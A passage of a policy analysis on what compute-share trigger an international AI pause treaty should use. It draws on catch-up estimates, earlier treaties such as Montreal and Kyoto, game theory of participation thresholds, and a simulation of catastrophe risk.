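5. Convert that share into H100-equivalents on the day the pause begins. If the signers added chips later, the holdout's percentage would fall without making it any less dangerous.

If the signers require 12 months and accept a 5% chance of failure, the formula has to give at least 23 months. That limits the outside share to 0.5%, or to 0.05% if the signers allow for pooling. The lower limit is about 25,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of 50 million. The table shows the results for other choices, all with the outside chips pooled.

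| Accepted chance of failure | Largest outside share if signers need 6 months | If signers need 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 16% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.007% |

The margin for error in step 3 is a judgment. The factor of 1.5 is smaller than the factor of two in the earlier example of a 12-month requirement because step 2 has already accounted for pooling. With a factor of two, accepting a 5% chance of failure over 12 months would allow only about 550 H100-equivalents outside the pause. The formula is hardly credible for a project that small, but no percentage trigger could stop a holdout from getting so few chips anyway.

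Signers should also avoid choosing a pessimistic value for each input separately. If they set three unrelated inputs at values that each have a 5% chance of being exceeded, the chance that all three are exceeded is one in 8,000. They would then demand a far higher trigger than they need to keep the chance of failure at 5%.

The same steps give the longest pause that a given trigger can support. With pooled chips, a 5% chance of failure and a four-month response time, an 80% trigger allows no pause, because the holdout could catch up before the signers could respond. A 95% trigger allows a pause of about two weeks, and a 99% trigger allows almost three months.

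## Whether 80% or 95% is arbitrary

In practice, a state brings all its chips into a pause or none of them, and two states have most of the world's chips. Signers therefore can't choose any outside share they like, although the catch-up formula allows any value. Suppose the United States has 75% of AI compute, China 15% and everyone else 10%, which are roughly the AI Futures Project's figures for 2024. Many different required percentages would then lead to the same pause.

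### Where a higher percentage changes something

With these shares, signers cannot reach any trigger above 25% without the United States. The table shows how much of the remaining countries' 10% they would still need once the United States has joined.

| Trigger | If China stays out | If China joins |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | none | none |
| 80% | half | none |
| 85% | all | none |
| 90% | the pause cannot begin | none |
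| 95% | the pause cannot begin | half |
| 99% | the pause cannot begin | nine tenths |

A pause can begin without China only if it has to cover no more than 85% of computing power. The choice between 80% and 95% is therefore mostly a choice about whether China must join before the pause begins.

Setting the trigger high enough to require China also adds most of the delay, unless the smaller holdouts pool their chips. On the estimate based on China's record, China would reach the halted frontier in 12 months with 15% of the world's compute. If China joins and the largest remaining holdout has 2%, the same formula gives that country about 18 months, assuming it starts as close to the frontier as China and uses its chips as well. Raising the trigger from 84% to 86% therefore adds about six months, while raising it from 86% to 95% adds none, because a country with 2% could still stay outside.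 If the small holdouts pooled all their chips, they would need about 13 months at 86% and 15 at 95%.

The boundary moves as countries buy chips. China's share is now probably between 6% and 10%, which puts the boundary between 90% and 94%. Today, a 92% trigger would require China's participation only if China's share is above 8%. A 95% trigger would require it on all these estimates, but by only one percentage point if the lowest is right.

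A threshold based on compute share also doesn't account for states that matter for other reasons. MIRI counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key members of a coalition because they control parts of the chip supply chain. Signers could reach a high percentage without either, and holdouts could then keep buying chips. The percentage also rises when countries join whose chips were never used for frontier AI. The five leading American laboratories probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so a pause could cover a large share of compute while stopping little frontier AI development.

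### Saying directly who must join

Signers who want China in the agreement could make its ratification a condition for starting the pause. The pause would begin once the United States, China and a few chip-supplying states had ratified, and nobody would have to count chips to check. But every state on the list would get a veto. If each has an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratify is 59% for a list of five states and 1% for a list of 44. Taiwan would also need a special arrangement, since most states do not recognise it as a country.

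A list doesn't limit how much computing power unlisted countries can have. Signers could cap the largest holdout by starting the pause only if no country outside it has more than, say, 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1% of today's total. China has several times that many, so it would have to join. A few other countries might have to as well, since the rest of the world has about nine million in total. The cap should apply to a country's whole stock, not just its largest project, because a government can merge projects after the pause begins.

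Unlike a percentage, a cap lets a country satisfy the signers without joining by keeping its stock of chips small and letting inspectors confirm it. Its main weakness is that ten countries just below the cap could combine five million H100-equivalents, so signers would need a second limit for countries that share chips or models.

The trigger could also be a minimum catch-up time, such as 18 months for the most advanced holdout. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a similar condition for two signatories. In its main example, which uses illustrative payoffs, the agreement can last only while a secret project would take at least 6.9 months longer to catch up than the other side would take to restart.

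| Trigger | What signers have to measure | Who can block the pause alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | every country's chips | any party with more than the permitted outside share | says nothing about who is outside |
| Named states | ratifications | every state on the list | ignores countries not on the list |
| Cap on the largest holdout | chips in the larger holdouts | any country above the cap | small holdouts can combine |
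| Minimum catch-up time | chips, staff, copying and pooling | any holdout that is too close | experts will disagree about the estimate |

A minimum catch-up time is closest to what the signers care about, but plausible estimates for China ranged from six weeks to more than two years, so any state that wanted to delay the pause could defend a low estimate. The negotiators of the Iran deal avoided this problem by using breakout time to set their goal and then writing centrifuge numbers into the text. Signers of a pause could do the same with catch-up time, then write in a short list of states that must join and a chip cap for everyone else.

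### How earlier treaties chose their numbers

Many treaties take effect only after enough states have ratified them, and several require those states to account for a minimum share of the activity that causes the problem.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 ratifications and two thirds of world consumption | in force after 16 months |
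| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 countries and 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions | in force after seven years, without the United States |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | 55 parties and 55% of world emissions | in force after 11 months |
| Ballast water convention, 2004 | 30 states and 35% of merchant shipping tonnage | in force after 13 years |
| Nuclear test ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | still not in force |

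Treaties that required a higher percentage did not take longer to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol had the highest percentage and took effect on the earliest date it allowed, while the ballast water convention had the lowest and took 13 years. What members had to do, and what countries lost by staying outside, seem to have mattered more.

The Montreal clause, in UNEP's *Article 16*, measures participation by estimated world consumption in 1986, the year before the treaty, so states could not change their weight by using more of the chemicals during the negotiations. An AI treaty could count chips as of a past date for the same reason, though this would miss any that a holdout bought afterwards.

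The Montreal Protocol relied on a trade ban, rather than the two-thirds figure, to bring in the remaining third. The ban covered trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that members never had to impose it, because the threat was enough. Other countries believed the threat because members had their own reason to enforce the ban, which would also have kept production from moving to non-members. From 1990, rich members also paid developing countries' compliance costs. According to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*, the treaty has since ended more than 98% of world consumption of these chemicals.

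MIRI's plan for AI has similar incentives, because countries that stay out lose access to chips and members can use the coalition's supervised data centres. Members would also have a reason to enforce the chip ban, since it keeps frontier development from moving abroad. But the ozone case was unusually easy because the companies that made the banned chemicals were also the best placed to sell the replacements. AI companies have no obvious replacement for their next models.

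The Kyoto Protocol shows that a percentage threshold can guarantee little. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, points out that the 55% threshold for bringing the treaty into force covered only industrialised countries' emissions, which were about 56% of the world total. Countries with just 31% of world emissions could therefore bring it into force. Several of them, including Russia, were already below their limits, so the limits would constrain countries with only 19% of world emissions. Those countries had to cut their emissions by a little over 5%, or about 1% of the world total.

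The 55% requirement also affected which countries had power over the treaty. At first no country could block Kyoto alone, because none had more than 45% of the relevant emissions. The United States had about 36% and Russia about 17%. When the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the others had only 64% between them, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, which many observers saw as part of what Russia received in return. Canada and Japan also used their position. Barrett reports that they insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land, which kept them in the treaty but weakened its effect.

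An AI pause with an 80% trigger would be open to the same pressure. With the 75/15/10 shares, full participation would exceed the trigger by 20 points. If China refuses, the margin falls to five points, and any country or group with more than 5% can demand concessions. A likely concession would be permission to keep training some models.

The Paris Agreement reached its threshold quickly, largely because each country chose its own target. Barrett later argued, in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that the agreement does not assure countries that others will act. The ballast water convention, which limits the spread of marine species in ships' water tanks, came so close to its 35% tonnage threshold in 2015 that officials had to recheck the figures. Finland's ratification put it over the threshold in 2016. Such disputes would be worse with chips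 because most chips, unlike ships, are not registered.

None of the percentages seems to have come from a calculation of how much damage non-members could do. The test ban treaty comes closest. The 44 states that must ratify it are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list roughly matches the ability to build a bomb. It is also the one that has not taken effect, because the United States, China, India and North Korea, among others, have not ratified it.

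These treaties could also work with an imprecise threshold, but an AI pause may not. A country with 5% of world emissions that stays outside a climate treaty causes roughly 5% of the emissions. But if a country with 5% of AI compute stays outside a pause and builds an AI that nobody can control, the damage depends little on the country's share of compute.

### Why a high threshold may be a bluff

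Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each country that pauses loses 9 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that pauses alone has a net loss of 7, so none will pause alone. If k countries pause, each of them gets 2k − 9, which is positive if k is at least 5. If all ten pause, each gets 11.

Without a trigger, a country would leave the group of ten, because it would avoid its own costs and still get 18 from the nine that remained. With a trigger of ten, the whole pause ends if one country leaves, so that country gets nothing. This removes the temptation to leave as long as the others keep their word, which is why economists often regard a requirement of full participation as ideal.

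The other countries might not keep their word. If one country refuses, the remaining nine would each get 9 by pausing without it and nothing by calling off the pause. They would be tempted to lower the trigger to nine, and a country that expects this has no reason to join. The threat to call off the pause becomes believable only when five countries are left, because if one of those refused, the other four would each lose 1 by pausing. So a trigger of ten might end up producing a pause of five.

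*International Climate Change Agreements*, part of a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, concludes that such threats are not credible in the vast majority of cases. It notes that treaties usually end up with more members than their clauses require, so one country's departure would not undo them. On this view, a participation clause mainly helps states coordinate by assuring each that it will not have to start alone.

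A conditional AI pause could fail because each state stays out on the grounds that the others have, as happened with Europe's conditional climate offers. According to Barrett, the European Community proposed a carbon tax in 1992 on condition that other rich countries adopted it too, and dropped the tax when they refused. At Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others would match it, and settled for 8% when they refused.

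This gives signers a practical reason to derive the trigger from danger, since they would have no reason to abandon such a trigger later. If they would be worse off pausing while China continued, China knows that its refusal would keep the race going. But if they wrote 95% into the treaty and would still gain from a pause with 86% participation, any country whose refusal would leave participation between those two figures can expect them to lower the number.

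The states that negotiate the trigger have an interest in where it is set. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) shows why all countries may agree to a threshold even if some do not intend to sign, because those countries can help write a rule that binds the others and benefit from the result. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) finds that requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power may be able to negotiate a lower threshold and stay outside. With the 75/15/10 shares, China would have a reason to prefer 80% to 95%, because the other countries could reach 80% without it but not 95%.

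People may also reject a threshold that lets others benefit for free. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports experiments in which players voted on how many had to join for an agreement to take effect. This worked very well when the best outcome required everyone, but when it required only some players, they often deliberately blocked agreements that would have left them better off, possibly because they thought it unfair that others could stay out. Governments may not behave like experimental subjects, but a legislature could plausibly refuse to stop its own companies while a competitor carries on.

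### What it costs to wait for China

A higher trigger takes longer to reach, and the race continues in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a simulation that helps to weigh this cost. It covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The chance of catastrophe builds up month by month:

monthly hazard = (danger of having the current AI + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

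S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later danger at every level of AI to 36% of what it would have been. A leader that pauses and moves its capability research budget into safety learns about twice as fast, so a year of this cuts it to about 11%.

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and to 27% if both do. On those numbers, China joining a one-year pause lowers the chance by only two percentage points, so waiting for it to join would be foolish.

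The near-equality depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, for example by intervening against its project. After a 12-month pause, the follower has caught up, but the leader still finishes first. The follower then never gets through the most dangerous stage, so its poor safety research does little harm. If the leader's success does not stop the follower, the results change completely.

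| | First finisher ends the danger | Both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A simple calculation shows what this means for the trigger. Suppose signers can start without China now or hold out for an agreement that includes it, and that they will race if they fail to get one. Holding out is better if the chance of success is more than

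(risk of racing − risk of pausing alone) ÷ (risk of racing − risk of pausing together)

If the first country to finish ends the danger, this is 51 ÷ 53, or 96%, for a 12-month joint pause and 70% for a 24-month one. If both countries continue to the end, it falls to 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Signers who believe that the leader could and would stop its rivals should therefore accept a low trigger unless they are fairly sure that China will join. Signers who don't believe this should wait for China even if it is unlikely to join.

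The calculation leaves out the risk that builds up during negotiations. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the leader's risk falls in the last three of the 18 months, so six months of bargaining adds little risk at the start and much more near the end.

The risk figures are partly assumptions. Gan set the leader's own risk at 75% to match a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If it were 25%, a race would carry a risk of only 28%, and any pause could reduce the risk by less. If the period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the best pause by the leader alone would leave a 49% risk, compared with 26% for a joint pause of 24 months. China's participation would then matter much more, even if the first to finish ended the danger.

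Signers could also reduce the risk from a holdout without getting it to join. When both countries continue to the end, the risk after a pause by the leader alone is 94%. That risk falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, or to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Signers would therefore have good reason to share safety methods with holdouts, as long as those methods did not also make AI more capable.

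### Who would accept which share

MIRI would tolerate almost no compute outside the pause. If it is right about superintelligence, both 80% and 95% are far too low. It wants countries to join the agreement at least as widely as they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. The draft agreement on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got nuclear weapons despite that treaty, so the draft also lets members act against any state that tries to build superintelligence. Any member that withdraws has to give up or disable its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period.

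The AI Futures Project's Plan A implies that having a fraction of a percent, or perhaps one percent, of computing power outside the pause is tolerable for about a decade. This assumes that the pause starts before AI can automate programming and that a shortage of chips keeps slowing research. Someone who accepts both assumptions can accept a few small holdouts, but not China staying outside the pause.

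The opposite view is that the United States could slow down alone for a time. In *America First*, mtslive notices a tension between the common claims that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down, and that Chinese companies make progress largely by copying public American models. If the second claim is true, slower American progress would also slow China, even without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation, supported mostly by a few interesting tweets, and proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones.

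Gan's model partly supports the idea, since the follower makes most of its progress by copying. If signers halved the rate of copying, the leader could pause for longer, and the risk would fall from 29% to 18%, again assuming that whoever finishes first ends the danger. But the follower keeps making progress during these pauses, which last until it catches up. That leaves no time to respond if the follower is faster than expected.

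*America First* also suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly while continuing to advance in private. This would protect their lead, but it would not be a pause, because an AI that escapes control is dangerous whether or not the public can use it.

When a country slows down alone, how it does so also matters. In Gan's simulation, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if nobody else is racing. With a follower racing, the same limit raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. Slowing down from the start works better. Spending 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout gives a global risk of 41%.

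People who want almost no compute outside the pause, or would accept about 1%, need a trigger far above 95%. People who think the United States can act alone need no trigger, or one of at most 75%. None of these positions leads to 80% or 95%. An 80% trigger makes the most sense for a short pause without China, and a 95% trigger for a longer pause that includes China but leaves out some smaller countries.

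Signers could therefore make the condition stricter as the pause goes on. The United States and its allies could begin the pause without China and end it after some months if China had not joined. They could agree to continue into a second or third year only if no country outside the pause had more than a fixed number of chips. The Montreal Protocol offers some precedent for tightening terms later, since its members adjusted and amended it seven times in its first 11 years.

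The deadline for China is hard to choose. If China has 15% of the world's compute and the signers need four months to respond, they have about eight months on the estimate based on China's record, and less than four on the one based on the leader's compute. Yet the threat to restart may not be credible that early. When Gan uses the scenario's own high risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader at first prefers to stay paused even while its rival advances. Restarting becomes the better choice only after 6.1 months of safety research. The deadline could therefore fall between about six and eight months on the longer estimate, but on the shorter one the signers would have to restart before China had any reason to believe they would.
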